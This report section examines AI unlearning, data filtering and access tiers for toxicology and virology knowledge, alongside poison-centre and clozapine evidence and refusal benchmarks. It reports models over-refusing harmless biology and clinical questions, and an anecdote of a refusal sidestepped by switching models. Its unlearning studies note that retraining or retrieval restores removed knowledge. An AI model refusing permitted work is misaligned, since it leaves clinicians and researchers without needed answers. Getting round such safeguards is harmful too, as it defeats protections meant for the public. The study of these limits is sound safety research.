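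The American treatment line shows how removing one fact can require removing others. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that the line is at 75 milligrams per litre at eight hours. If the model still has the starting value of 150 at four hours and the rule that the line halves every four hours, it can calculate the deleted value. It could also double the value at twelve hours. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete the other points or the rule that connects them, and the nurse needs both.

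*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a method meant to limit the damage from removal. The method traces an unwanted fact back to the facts that support it, then selects which of those to remove. This should make removal more thorough, but in toxicology, clinicians usually need the supporting facts too.

### Shared mechanisms and separable procedures

When a protective use and a harmful use share a mechanism, a developer can sometimes remove the explanation of the mechanism and keep the protective use, since a model can follow an antidote protocol without knowing why it works. This is harder with models that work on viruses. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a category of models that take a viral sequence and predict how easily the virus spreads or how well it resists drugs. Public health officials want those predictions when a new variant appears,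 but someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would want them too, and the model makes the same calculation for both.

When the knowledge is a procedure, a developer could in principle delete the method for making a poison and keep the treatment. Barez and colleagues object that a model may reassemble the method from harmless parts.

One argument distinguishes knowledge from capability. A piece of knowledge, such as the boiling point of a solvent, can be fairly local in the model's parameters. A capability combines many pieces, often from different subjects, so it spreads across the parameters. Deleting one synthesis leaves behind general chemistry and reasoning skill, which the developer can't also delete without ruining the model for chemists. The model might use them to rebuild the synthesis, or even to suggest a different route to the same substance that a safety team wasn't looking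 for.

It is hard to check whether unlearning has worked, because a model that no longer recites a procedure in a test may still be able to reconstruct it. Barez and colleagues think unlearning works best for identifiable data, such as one person's private details. They think it is harder for knowledge spread over many documents, harder still when the danger depends on who is asking, and hardest for abilities that emerge from combining pieces of knowledge. They conclude that unlearning can be only one part of a safety system.

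They rely on reasoning and other people's results, and ran no experiment of their own on reconstruction. How strong their argument is depends on how well the model reasons. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text did not rebuild enough biology to do better than guessing on one set of questions, but they had only 6.9 billion parameters. The strongest current models reason far better and would probably rebuild more, but even they may struggle with practical details that can't be deduced from a textbook.

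*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers a more hopeful result. The researchers identified the parameters that mattered most when a model wrote harmful answers, then removed, or pruned, those parameters. The model stopped producing coherent harmful answers and remained useful for other work. As a control, they pruned the parameters behind answers to 1,000 trivia questions. Factual knowledge was harder to separate from the model's other abilities, perhaps because it relies on parameters that the model uses for language in general.

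A developer may find it easier to remove a model's tendency to write harmful answers than to remove the facts in them. This helps when a harmful answer looks different from a helpful one, but it won't help with the line about treatment, because the nurse and the poisoner would get the same sentence.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Researchers have long suspected that removing one subject from a model does more damage to another when the model stores the two in overlapping ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia articles. Between models, they varied the share of training steps, from none to all, that used selective gradient masking, which steers knowledge of one subject into a small part of the model. The more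 they used it, the further apart the model's internal representations of biology and other subjects became.

They then tried to unlearn biology from all six models with the same three methods, including RMU. For the same amount of biology lost, the models with the best-separated subjects lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled model under two of the methods, and about three quarters as much under the third. The damage was greatest in medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, partly because the methods protected only the more distant subjects.

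The experiment is good evidence that overlap causes some of the damage, although masking may have changed the models in other ways. It also suggests that developers can prepare for removal by keeping subjects apart during training. They can't do this for the treatment line, because there is only one fact to store.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured the damage using the same subjects as Rathi and Radford, with medicine as the domain to forget and biology as its closest neighbour. They filtered out the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text, and then used some of them to train the model against medicine.

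Once every 50 training steps, Glarou and Jaggi reversed the usual update and made the model worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

ordinary step: new parameters = old parameters − η × (gradient on retained text)

suppression step: new parameters = old parameters + c × η × (gradient on medical text)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of an ordinary step, and c sets how much stronger the suppression is. For the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, c was 3.

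They compared this method with document filtering alone, token filtering, and RMU applied to a filtered model after training. The table shows how much each method raised task loss compared with a model trained on all the data. Task loss rises as the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answers to test questions, so a larger number means more lost knowledge.

| Method (1 billion parameters) | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
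|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

All four methods damaged biology several times as much as general subjects. Suppression was the most selective, raising loss on biology by about 14% as much as loss on medicine, compared with 24% for RMU and about a third for the two kinds of filtering. Further training on medical text can undo all four methods, but undoing suppression took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering.

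Removal looks less selective when models are tested on predicting scientific text instead of answering questions. In the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, every variant that Glarou and Jaggi compared raised the loss on biology abstracts at least as much as on medical papers. The separation improved in larger models, but nobody knows whether it would keep improving in models of commercial size.

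The same experiments show how easily a developer could miss this kind of damage. Training software keeps running averages of past gradients to decide how large each change to the model should be. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept one set of averages for ordinary training and another for suppression. When they used one set for both, the smallest model's loss on biology text rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57. Its loss on general text was almost the same either way, so a company that checked only general ability would not have noticed that the model could no longer handle biology.

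### Harmless questions near a forbidden subject

A model can also keep its knowledge of a neighbouring subject but fail to use it when the question mentions something forbidden. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that had unlearned hazardous biology through RMU. When asked which pigment makes plants green, the model correctly answered chlorophyll. When the same question followed a preface about biosecurity, it replied with a few words of nonsense.

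They found the same weakness in larger tests. As in Li and colleagues' tests, RMU barely lowered Zephyr-7B's score for general knowledge. But when the researchers placed a question about hazardous subjects before each ordinary one, the model's score on the ordinary questions fell from 55.9% to 29.5%, not far above guessing. *BLUR* (2025) reports a similar problem. When someone asks a forbidden question and a permitted one together, the unlearned model's reply contains much less of the permitted information than when they ask the permitted question alone.

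This would be a constant problem in toxicology. A nurse who asks how to support a patient's breathing after a poisoning has to name the poison, even though the answer is ordinary intensive care. A model that gives confused answers whenever a question mentions a poison would fail on the questions the hospital bought it to answer.

Ling and colleagues traced part of the problem to the random direction in which RMU pushes a model's activations. This can also scramble the activations for a harmless question that contains a hazardous word. Their method instead moves the activations for hazardous text towards the nearest of 5,000 examples collected from ordinary text. On Zephyr-7B, it removed nearly as much hazardous biology knowledge as RMU, and the model scored 42.2% on ordinary questions that followed a hazardous one.

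That is a real improvement, but still well below the original 55.9%. The researchers also varied the direction in which they moved the activations. Pushing them away from ordinary text removed more hazardous knowledge but did more damage to performance on neighbouring questions. Better methods can therefore reduce the damage, but this experiment gives no reason to expect them to eliminate it.

### Forgetting patients with the same disease

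A more realistic test of unlearning in medicine is to make a model forget particular patients, which developers sometimes want to do for privacy reasons. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 8,820 published, de-identified patient notes and more than 50,000 questions and answers about them. They then used four unlearning methods to make it forget some of the patients.

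When the researchers chose the patients to be forgotten at random, two of the methods, RMU and SimNPO, removed very little. The other two often succeeded only by making the model repeat itself meaninglessly. The pattern changed when all the forgotten patients had the same type of disease. As the researchers raised the number of forgotten cancer patients from 441 to 2,205, the score for questions about the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37 (1 is perfect) under both RMU and SimNPO. Scores for patients with other diseases stayed between about 0.90 and 0.95.

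Davoudi and colleagues conclude that making a model forget patients erodes medical knowledge that also applies to others, and warn that many deletion requests together could worsen care for people who never made one. The experiment doesn't show that forgetting a single patient erodes this shared knowledge. The largest removal took 83% of the cancer patients in the data. The questions also asked about particular patients and were designed so that general medical knowledge wouldn't be enough to answer them. A model might fail to recall someone's scan results and still understand cancer. The drop does show that unlearning spreads to medically similar patients, which is worrying for anyone who wants to remove knowledge of one group of poisons and keep the rest of toxicology.

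*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found a related pattern in individual facts. Before unlearning, models were better at recalling facts with many strong connections to other facts. One common unlearning method reversed this, leaving those facts the least likely to survive, probably because it kept disturbing the parameters they shared. The correlation was weak, and a different method did not cause the reversal. Still, a drug's toxic threshold is connected to many facts about diagnosis, treatment and how the body processes the drug. A method that removed the threshold in this way would probably disturb some of that knowledge too.

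### Keeping medicine and forgetting everything else

Instead of listing what a medical model should forget, a developer can list what it should keep. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, trained models to keep medicine and forget everything else, using this loss:

Loss = λ × F + (1 − λ) × R

F = average log-probability that the model gives to text it has written itself

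R = average negative log-probability that the model gives to medical questions and answers

Training minimizes the total. The forget term, F, shrinks as the model spreads its predictions more evenly over all possible next words. With only four possible words, for instance, the model might go from giving one of them a 70% chance to giving each 25%, which is the same as guessing at random. The retain term, R, shrinks as the model gets better at predicting medical answers, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. When the predictions are close enough to even, the software replaces the reply with a fixed refusal.

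Exclusive unlearning worked very well against harmful requests in general. One model with 3 billion parameters originally complied with 18.1% of the disguised harmful requests in one test. Ordinary medical training raised this to 60.3%, showing that specialising a model can weaken its safeguards. After exclusive unlearning, the model complied with 0.1%. It did about as well on medical exam questions as it had after ordinary medical training, but it could no longer solve any problems in a school mathematics test.

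None of this prevents the harmful use of medical knowledge. The retain term rewards the model for every correct medical answer in its training data, including answers about when to give an antidote. The loss cannot penalise the harmful use of such an answer, because the words are the same as in its protective use.

Sasaki and colleagues also looked at where questions lay in the model's internal representation. The model forgot the harmful questions, which came from general collections and lay far from medicine, but kept many everyday questions about health and biology that lay close to it. A question about poisoning someone would presumably lie close to toxicology, so the model would probably keep that too.

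Exclusive unlearning could still suit a hospital that wants a model that can't write malicious software. It narrows what the specialist model can do, which leaves fewer ways to misuse it. Its developers recommend it only where nobody will train the model further, because more training can bring the harmful answers back.

### Viral proteins and vaccine research

Developers may be able to separate harmful from protective knowledge more cleanly in protein models, because they can sort proteins by the organism they come from. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used model that learns patterns in protein sequences, on data with and without viral proteins. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

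In one test, researchers had the models predict how mutations affect a protein, then compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means that a model ranked the mutations perfectly. In the largest model, filtering out viral proteins lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and left the score on other proteins unchanged. The effect of filtering increased with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. The score on other proteins rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

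When the researchers filtered out only some families of viruses, the models' performance fell mostly on those families. This is evidence against a strong version of the argument from harmless parts, because the models did not readily infer one viral family from the others, at least when predicting sequences. But a protein model doesn't reason through a problem as a large language model can, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

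Knowledge about viral proteins can protect as well as harm, so filtering these proteins out also removes protective knowledge. Vaccine designers need to know which mutations a viral protein can tolerate, because some of them let a virus escape antibodies. Antiviral drug researchers need to know which mutations might cause resistance. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) lists predicting the effects of mutations among the ordinary uses of biological models, along with interpreting patients' genetic variants. The filter makes a model worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations for everyone who works on viruses.

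The loss was also very uneven across virus families. The largest model lost 0.342 on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and almost nothing on the family that includes influenza. In this test, the researchers could be confident of a loss only for retroviruses. If other models behaved the same way, HIV researchers would bear most of the loss, and the filter would do little to limit predictions about influenza, which has caused several pandemics.

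Nobody seems to have measured how much such a filter hinders an actual vaccine or antiviral project. ESM-2 was already weaker on viral proteins than some other models, so a laboratory that depended on these predictions might use one of those instead. Fairly little further training on viral sequences can also restore the lost ability, which weakens the safeguard but limits the harm to legitimate research. A vaccine laboratory could do this if it has the data and someone who can train a model. Because retraining can undo the filter, the researchers suggest that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data.

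### When documents return the missing facts

A model doesn't need to remember a fact that it can look up. A hospital could connect its own model to treatment guidelines or a poisons database. If the developer had removed toxicology from that model, the first relevant guideline it retrieved would restore much of the missing information.

The closest direct evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered language models could still use hazardous material when someone supplied it with the question. The protein researchers expect a similar weakness in models that look up related sequences before making a prediction, but they didn't test any. There seems to be no published test of a medical model that had its toxicology knowledge removed and was then given a search tool.

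A hospital might see this weakness as an advantage, because it could use a model without detailed toxicology and let only its verified clinicians search a poisons database through it. The nurse would get the guideline's treatment advice, with a source to check, while a member of the public using the same model without the database would not. The protection would then come mainly from limiting who can access the documents, and it would fail if the model could also search the open internet, where prescribing information is free to read.

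Looking facts up may also work less well than knowing them. A model has to recognise that a question involves a poison before it can look the poison up. A model without medical knowledge might also find the right guideline but misread it, for example by applying advice for a single overdose to a patient who took tablets over two days.

### Missing warnings

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take a cold remedy on top of their usual painkiller. Both may contain paracetamol, so a good answer would warn them to check. A model that has lost its knowledge of toxicity might say yes. This missing warning is a third kind of error, distinct from refusing a legitimate question or helping someone who wants to do harm.

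Teaching the model to decline questions about poisons won't reliably prevent an accidental poisoning when the person has asked only about a cold. The same could happen when someone asks how to clean a bathroom with two products that are dangerous together. In both cases the user doesn't know about the danger, and a model can warn them only if it has that knowledge.

Barez and colleagues call the general problem a blind spot. In their example from computer security, a model that no longer understands a type of weakness may fail to recognise and avoid it in new software. They don't test this, but research on toxic language provides some evidence. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) argue that leaving abusive text out of training makes a model worse at recognising abuse and responding to it properly.

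Their remedy is to let the model read risky words without training it to write them. The model is trained to predict only the harmless words that follow, and it must understand the risky words to do that well. In a safety leaflet, for example, it might read which two cleaning products react, but be trained to predict only the advice to leave the room and get fresh air. In their experiments, models trained this way became better at recognising toxic language without producing more of it.

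*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) rewrites harmful web pages instead of just discarding them. The new text may add context, show a refusal or present the subject as educational material. A developer could similarly make sure that the training data always describes a poison together with its warnings and treatment. This would shape how the model uses the dangerous knowledge but would not remove it.

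Neither experiment involved poisons, and nobody appears to have counted how many warnings a model misses after losing its knowledge of toxicology. Researchers could easily test this by asking a filtered and an unfiltered model the same everyday questions, each with a hidden hazard, and having pharmacists check which answers mention the hazard. Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave confident nonsense about the cause of botulism, which suggests that the filtered model would do badly.

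## What happens to people who are refused advice they need?

Developers can count the questions a model refuses but rarely learn what the people who asked did next. Poison centres provide better evidence, because on two occasions an American centre stopped answering the public and researchers compared what people did with and without it.

### A recorded message in California

In 1993 a large county in California lost the funding for its poison centre. Until 1994, members of the public who rang heard a recording that told them to dial 911, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Forging a Poison Prevention and Control System* (2004). The emergency operator could then put them through to a neighbouring centre, so expert advice was still available, but callers had to make a second call to a number most people associate with ambulances.

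*The costs and outcomes of restricting public access to poison control centers* (Phillips and colleagues, 1998) reports interviews with 270 people who had tried to ring about a child during the block and 279 who rang after direct access returned. The researchers judged whether each child had received care in the right place, either at home or in a health facility. The place was wrong for 14% of the blocked callers and 2% of the others. The blocked callers never got any professional advice in 14% of cases, and 66% of those cases involved a potentially toxic substance.

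For every 1,000 callers, the block raised the number of children treated in the wrong place from 20 to 140. Given the sample sizes, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 165. About 140 callers in every 1,000 got no advice, including roughly 92 whose child had been exposed to something potentially toxic. The two groups of 140 may overlap, so they cannot be added together.

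These figures don't count injuries, because the wrong place was sometimes a hospital when the child would have been fine at home. The study was also far too small to detect a change in deaths. Phillips and colleagues estimated that each blocked call cost $10.89 for society as a whole and $33.14 for whoever paid for the health care.

A chatbot that refuses a question and gives the number of a poison centre does much the same as the recording. Most blocked callers (86%) still got professional advice somewhere, but one in seven did not, although they had been worried enough about a child to call. A refusal that gave no number would presumably leave more people without advice. But parents today can search the internet, which few could do in 1993.

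### Louisiana without a poison centre

Louisiana closed its statewide poison centre in 1988. King and Palmisano, in *Poison Control Centers* (1991), compared Louisiana with Alabama, which kept its centre open throughout. People in the two states had handled poisonings in almost the same way before the closure, so Alabama is a good guide to what would have happened in Louisiana had its centre stayed open.

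After Louisiana closed its poison control centre, people there went to a hospital or clinic on their own at up to four times the Alabama rate, and they managed poisonings at home less than half as often. The Institute of Medicine reports that such visits didn't increase in Alabama during the same period, so a regional trend is an unlikely explanation. King and Palmisano estimate that the unnecessary visits cost up to $1.4 million a year, whereas closing the centre had saved the state about $400,000 a year. Louisiana found money in its 1992 budget to reopen the centre after poisoning victims began to fill emergency rooms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial Difficulties Threaten the Nation's Poison-Control* (1995).

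Most of these families made the safer mistake of going to hospital unnecessarily. Such a trip takes time and money and lengthens the queue for other patients, but it seldom harms the child.

Doctors' offices would probably make the same mistake. Austin, Brooks and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Primary Care Offices*, phoned 100 offices in the region of an Arizona poison centre and asked how staff would handle several situations if the centre didn't exist. When a child had swallowed an unknown pill, 92 offices would have sent the family to an emergency department or told them to call 911. Across all the situations, the figure was 82.5%. The poison centre managed 74% of its cases without sending anyone to a health facility.

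The offices had only a one-line description of each case, and some might have been less cautious if they could have asked questions. Even so, a medical model without toxicology knowledge would be in a similar position. It could send everyone to hospital, which would be safe for each patient but expensive if millions of people used the model.

### What an answered call is worth

The most recent estimate of the centres' value comes from the research organisation RAND. Metz, Marsolais and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments*, estimate that American poison centres produce about $3.1 billion in benefits a year, or $16.77 for every dollar they spend. Other methods and assumptions gave returns of about $13 to $29 per dollar. America's Poison Centers, the association that accredits the centres, paid for the research, and senior staff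 from five centres advised on it.

Estimates of how much the centres save depend on what callers would have done without them. In 2023 the centres handled nearly 1.4 million cases of human exposure in which the patient stayed out of a health facility. Metz and colleagues assume that 45% of those patients would otherwise have gone to an emergency department, at an average cost of $1,336, which gives a saving of about $825 million a year from emergency visits alone. The 45% is the average of nine studies, whose results ranged from 22% to 70%. Most of them only asked callers what they would have done. The saving would be about $400 million at 22% and nearly $1.3 billion at 70%.

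An earlier valuation, the Lewin Group's *Final Report on the Value of the Poison Center System* (2012), put the return at $13.39 per dollar, but the same association, under its former name, commissioned that one too. The Institute of Medicine, which did its own review of the older research, criticised one widely quoted estimate for assuming that people who could have stayed at home would be admitted to hospital as often as other poisoning patients. It still found convincing evidence that each dollar spent on advising the public saves several dollars in health care.

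The Institute of Medicine also describes a 1996 analysis in which Harrison and colleagues asked a panel of toxicologists to estimate how patients would fare with and without a poison centre. For children under 13 who had taken too much cough or cold medicine, the estimated risk of illness or injury was 0.4% if the family rang a centre first and 1% if there was no centre. The risk of death was 6 in a million with a centre and 20 in a million without. These are expert judgements rather than counts of patients, but they are among the few figures that measure the loss directly in health rather than money.

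### Clozapine and the missing paperwork

In California and Louisiana, the whole public lost a service. Rules that limit access to qualified people can also interrupt care for those who qualify. This happened in the United States with clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that other medicines haven't controlled.

Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Eight patients in Finland died of it soon after the drug's launch there in the 1970s. Because of this risk, the FDA required regular blood tests when it approved clozapine in 1989. In 2015 it combined the manufacturers' registers into one safety programme, which required prescribers and pharmacies to be certified, patients to enrol, and pharmacists to confirm each patient's blood result before handing over the tablets.

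The worst disruption came on 15 November 2021, when the programme changed contractors and computer systems and every prescriber and pharmacy had to certify again. In a letter published by the American Psychiatric Nurses Association (APNA, 2021), professional bodies passed on reports of phone waits of 4 to 7.5 hours. Some pharmacies stopped dispensing clozapine. Within four days the FDA suspended some of the rules to let pharmacists dispense it without the programme's authorisation, and the following February it extended the suspension indefinitely, according to *APA Files FOIA Request With FDA Seeking Resolution to Clozapine REMS Problems*.

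It is hard to say how many patients went without their medication. In a 2022 survey by NAMI, an American advocacy group for people with mental illness, 70 of 106 respondents reported trouble getting a prescription filled since the change. The survey was small, people with a grievance were more likely to answer it, and respondents could include problems they had only heard about.

The clozapine programme depended heavily on people being able to bypass it. Before a public meeting in November 2024, the FDA wrote that more than 45,000 patients a year could have had their treatment withheld or delayed if it had enforced every rule. It then withdrew that sentence in a correction and wrote instead that the programme's exceptions had let 64,208 patients get clozapine without meeting all the conditions (FDA, 2024).

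At the FDA advisers' meeting, dozens of patients and carers described relapses and self-harm after pharmacies refused refills. Psychiatric News (2024) reported that many of the patients had taken the required blood test but were refused because paperwork was missing or pharmacy staff didn't know the rules. The advisers voted 14 to 1 against the programme.

Doctors who prescribed clozapine were less hostile to its blood-test rule. Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 196 of them for *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*. While 60% agreed that the rule often delayed treatment, about two-thirds thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The survey left out doctors who didn't prescribe clozapine, some of whom may have avoided it because of the paperwork.

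The FDA ended the programme on 13 June 2025. In its explanation (FDA, 2025), it found that prescribers now understand the risk much better than they did in 1989, that the warnings on the label are enough, and that the programme could keep patients from treatment. It did not conclude that the drug had become safe, and it still recommends the blood tests.

Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, examined the records of 201,335 Americans with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The FDA stopped expecting people to follow the REMS rules shortly before March 2025. New clozapine prescriptions rose gradually, from an average of 9.86 per 10,000 patients a month before March 2025 to 14.99 afterwards. The number of new prescriptions fell from 154 a month to 140, but the rate rose because the number of patients in the data fell faster.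 Some of the increase may therefore reflect a change in whose records the database held, and Preusch and colleagues don't claim that ending the programme caused it.

The clozapine rules protected patients from a side effect rather than from deliberate poisoning, so their history can't show whether an access tier would prevent misuse, but it does show how a tier can fail people who are entitled to use it. A licensed doctor and a patient with a normal blood test could still lose access because a form was missing or nobody answered the phone. A nurse whose hospital login stopped working at three in the morning would have the same problem with a toxicology model. An emergency override, equivalent to the FDA's exceptions, would give the nurse the answer immediately and leave a record for someone to check the next day.

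### How often AI models refuse

Current models hardly ever refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) asked four commercial models 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 0.44% of them overall, with rates of 1.5% in Swahili, 2% in Zulu and zero in English. The other three refused less than 0.1%. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten times, Claude Fable 5 refused three times and the other 18 never refused.

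Most of Opus's ten refusals were about psychiatric medicines or were replies to clinicians asking about a patient's care. So even when the average refusal rate is low, the rate can be higher among the professionals who most need a specific answer.

Models handle biology requests less consistently. *RefusalBench* (2026) included prompts written as legitimate research requests, and three models refused more than half of them. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these harmless prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals clearly weren't based on risk. Mistral Large 3 refused fewer than 1% of prompts at every level of risk, which avoids wrongful refusals but would also let through most dangerous requests. The average refusal rate across all models was 30.2%, but that includes prompts a model arguably should refuse.

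| Legitimate questions about | Model | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| General medicine (*HealMed*) | GPT-5.4 | 0.06% |
| General medicine (*HealMed*) | GPT-4o | 0.44% |
| Mental health (*HealthBench-Psych*) | Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% |
| Biology (SecureBio) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.7% |
| Biology research (*RefusalBench*) | GPT-5.5 | 57.9% |

The last two rows differ so much partly because the tests use different questions. In SecureBio's test, GPT-5.6 Sol, a close successor to GPT-5.5, allowed nearly all the harmless requests. *BioTIER* (2026) also reports fewer refusals of harmless questions than *RefusalBench*. Most of the 52 models it tested answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, and models could refuse more of the dangerous topics without refusing more of the harmless ones.

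*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) suggests why some tests produce so many refusals. It gave biology tasks to 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Many refused routine research because of alarming words in the request, but missed real hazards hidden in files describing a protein's structure.

That is a bad sign for toxicology, where nearly every legitimate question contains an alarming word. Nobody seems to have published how often models refuse such questions, although the test would be easy to design. Poison centres have years of records of what nurses and doctors ask them, and a researcher could remove the patients' details and put those questions to any model.

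Such a test would have to count incomplete answers as well as refusals. *HealMed* counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained nothing useful. In *RefusalBench*, another 15.8% of replies were partial answers. A reply that gave the nurse everything except the treatment line would count as an answer in most of these tests.

Models can also be too willing to answer, and a low refusal rate helps people only if the answers are right. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models medical questions along with invented evidence. It found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 replies, even to potentially hazardous questions. The false evidence often misled the models.

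Individual scientists complain about refusals much more than one would expect from these medical figures. In September 2026, Constantinides and Quick (*Asking open models about molecular biology*) asked several models how a soap-like plant compound helps to remove human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models gave good answers. This one anecdote can't show how often such refusals happen, but it does show that a determined user can get around one by switching models, in this case for as little as four cents. A scientist or a persistent attacker has time to do that, but a parent with a sick child may not.

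### When a refusal is worth its cost

Whether a developer should withhold an answer depends on how many people a refusal would actually stop, and on how much each of them would have done or lost. For any one question, let:

p = the share of people asking who intend harm

H = the average harm that one of them would do with the answer

B = the average benefit that a legitimate user loses by going without it

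s = the share of harmful users who would find the answer elsewhere

t = the share of legitimate users who would find it elsewhere

Refusing everyone prevents harm only from people who intend it and can't find the answer elsewhere. Averaged over everyone who asks, that is worth p(1 − s)H. The cost falls on legitimate users who can't find it elsewhere either, and comes to (1 − p)(1 − t)B. The developer should therefore withhold the answer only if:

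p(1 − s)H > (1 − p)(1 − t)B

Suppose one user in 50,000 intends harm, and that nine in ten harmful users and half of legitimate users would find the answer elsewhere if refused. Refusing all 50,000 would leave about 25,000 legitimate users without an answer and have a one-in-ten chance of stopping the harmful user. Refusing is then justified only if the harm that person would do is at least about 250,000 times the benefit one legitimate user loses (25,000 divided by 0.1).

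These shares are guesses, and the ratio changes with them. If one user in 10,000 intended harm, the ratio would be about 50,000. The California data give a measured share of people who get no professional advice, at least when the refusal points to a good alternative. If 14% of legitimate users went without advice, instead of half, the ratio in the original example would be about 70,000.

For ordinary medicines, even these lower ratios are hard to reach. On the original assumptions, if a million people ask about cough and cold medicine, 20 intend harm and only two of those can't find the answer elsewhere. Refusing everyone would therefore prevent at most two deaths, assuming each of the two would otherwise have killed one person. Harrison and colleagues' estimates imply that losing a poison centre's advice leads to about 14 more deaths and about 6,000 more cases of illness or injury per million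 childhood overdoses. Their figures already allow for families who would manage in other ways.

Many people who ask a chatbot about a medicine haven't taken too much of it, and the chatbot's advice may be worse than a poison centre's. But answering would still prevent more deaths than it caused if more than one in seven of the million people were dealing with a real overdose and the model's advice was as good as a poison centre's. Counting non-fatal cases strengthens the argument for answering, as does the public labelling of medicines, which makes it easy for a poisoner to find the same facts elsewhere.

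With an agent that could kill thousands, H can be large enough to outweigh everything else. Suppose only one user in ten million intends such an attack, and half of the harmful users and half of the legitimate ones would find the answer elsewhere. Withholding the answer would then leave about ten million legitimate users without it for each attacker it stopped. If the answer gave the attacker a 1% chance of starting an outbreak that killed ten million people, the expected harm would be 100,000 deaths. Withholding it would be right unless the legitimate users who went without it lost, on average, more than the equivalent of a hundredth of a life each.

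Few questions about making or spreading such an agent would meet that condition, because doctors don't need the answers to treat the victims. Some questions from a vaccine laboratory might meet it. The result also depends on the model giving an attacker real help that is hard to find elsewhere. If the answer is in any textbook, s is close to 1 and a refusal achieves very little, however severe the attack.

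An access tier changes the calculation by giving legitimate users another way to get the answer. In the original example, if verification raised the share of legitimate users who got it from 50% to 99%, the ratio would fall from 250,000 to 5,000. The developer could then justify withholding much more from everyone else. But the clozapine programme is a reason not to assume 99%, and some legitimate users, such as a parent at home, have no licence to show.

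The share of harmful users also depends on the conversation, as well as the topic. If someone has spent an hour describing their despair and then asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, there might be a one in ten chance that they would use the answer to hurt themselves. They may also act before looking anywhere else, so s might be only a half. With t also at a half, the ratio falls to nine, and the model should clearly withhold the answer.

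That result applies only to the number. The same rule favours including the protective parts of a safe completion, such as contact details for a crisis line, because they do almost nothing to help anyone cause harm.

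## Does knowing who the user is show what the user intends?

An access tier gives the nurse the paracetamol treatment line and withholds it from most other people. This improves safety only if verified users are less likely to mean harm than everyone else. A check can establish up to three things about a user: who they are (identity), whether they have the training to use the answer properly (competence), and what they intend to do with it (purpose).

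Neither a passport nor a professional licence shows what a user intends. A passport shows only identity, while a licence also shows competence if the developer confirms that it belongs to the person presenting it. The credentials in Wybitul's framework are only indirect evidence of motive, in that people who could lose their careers may be less inclined to misuse what they learn.

The purpose of a single question is easier to establish than a person's general intentions. Suppose a hospital builds its model into the patient record system. When the nurse opens a patient's file and asks whether to give the antidote, the model can check that the patient has a paracetamol result and is on the nurse's ward.

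| What the user shows | Identity | Competence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID | Yes | No | No |
| Licence matched to its holder | Yes | Yes, in the licensed field | No |
| Employer's login | Yes, unless staff share it | Usually | Only that the job could involve such questions |
| Approved research project | Usually | Usually | The purpose the applicant stated |
| Question asked from a patient's file | Yes, unless staff share logins | Usually | Probably treatment |

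Even the check in the last row doesn't prove intent, since a nurse who wanted to harm that patient would also pass it. It also doesn't work for a pharmacist studying for an exam or a toxicologist writing a guideline, because neither is asking about a particular patient.

### The case against Connor Bowman

Connor Bowman is an American doctor who also worked as a poison specialist, and prosecutors accuse him of poisoning his wife. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has convicted him.

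The doctor charged with poisoning Betty Bowman, his wife, had good credentials. He earned his medical degree in 2021, received a Minnesota licence in July 2022 and trained at the Mayo Clinic. In early August 2023 he was also answering poison calls for the University of Kansas, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Ex-Mayo doctor poisoned wife, wanted autopsy halted and her body cremated immediately, charges say* (2023). Bowman, a pharmacist at Mayo, went into hospital on 16 August and died four days later. The medical examiner's office concluded that she died from a gout medicine that nobody had prescribed for her.

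The criminal complaint alleges that Connor Bowman used university devices to search for that medicine during the weeks when he was taking calls, although none of his calls concerned it. The searches look odd only when compared with the call records. Without those records, they would look like a poison specialist reading about a poison. Even the comparison is weak evidence by itself, because specialists presumably read about drugs between calls too.

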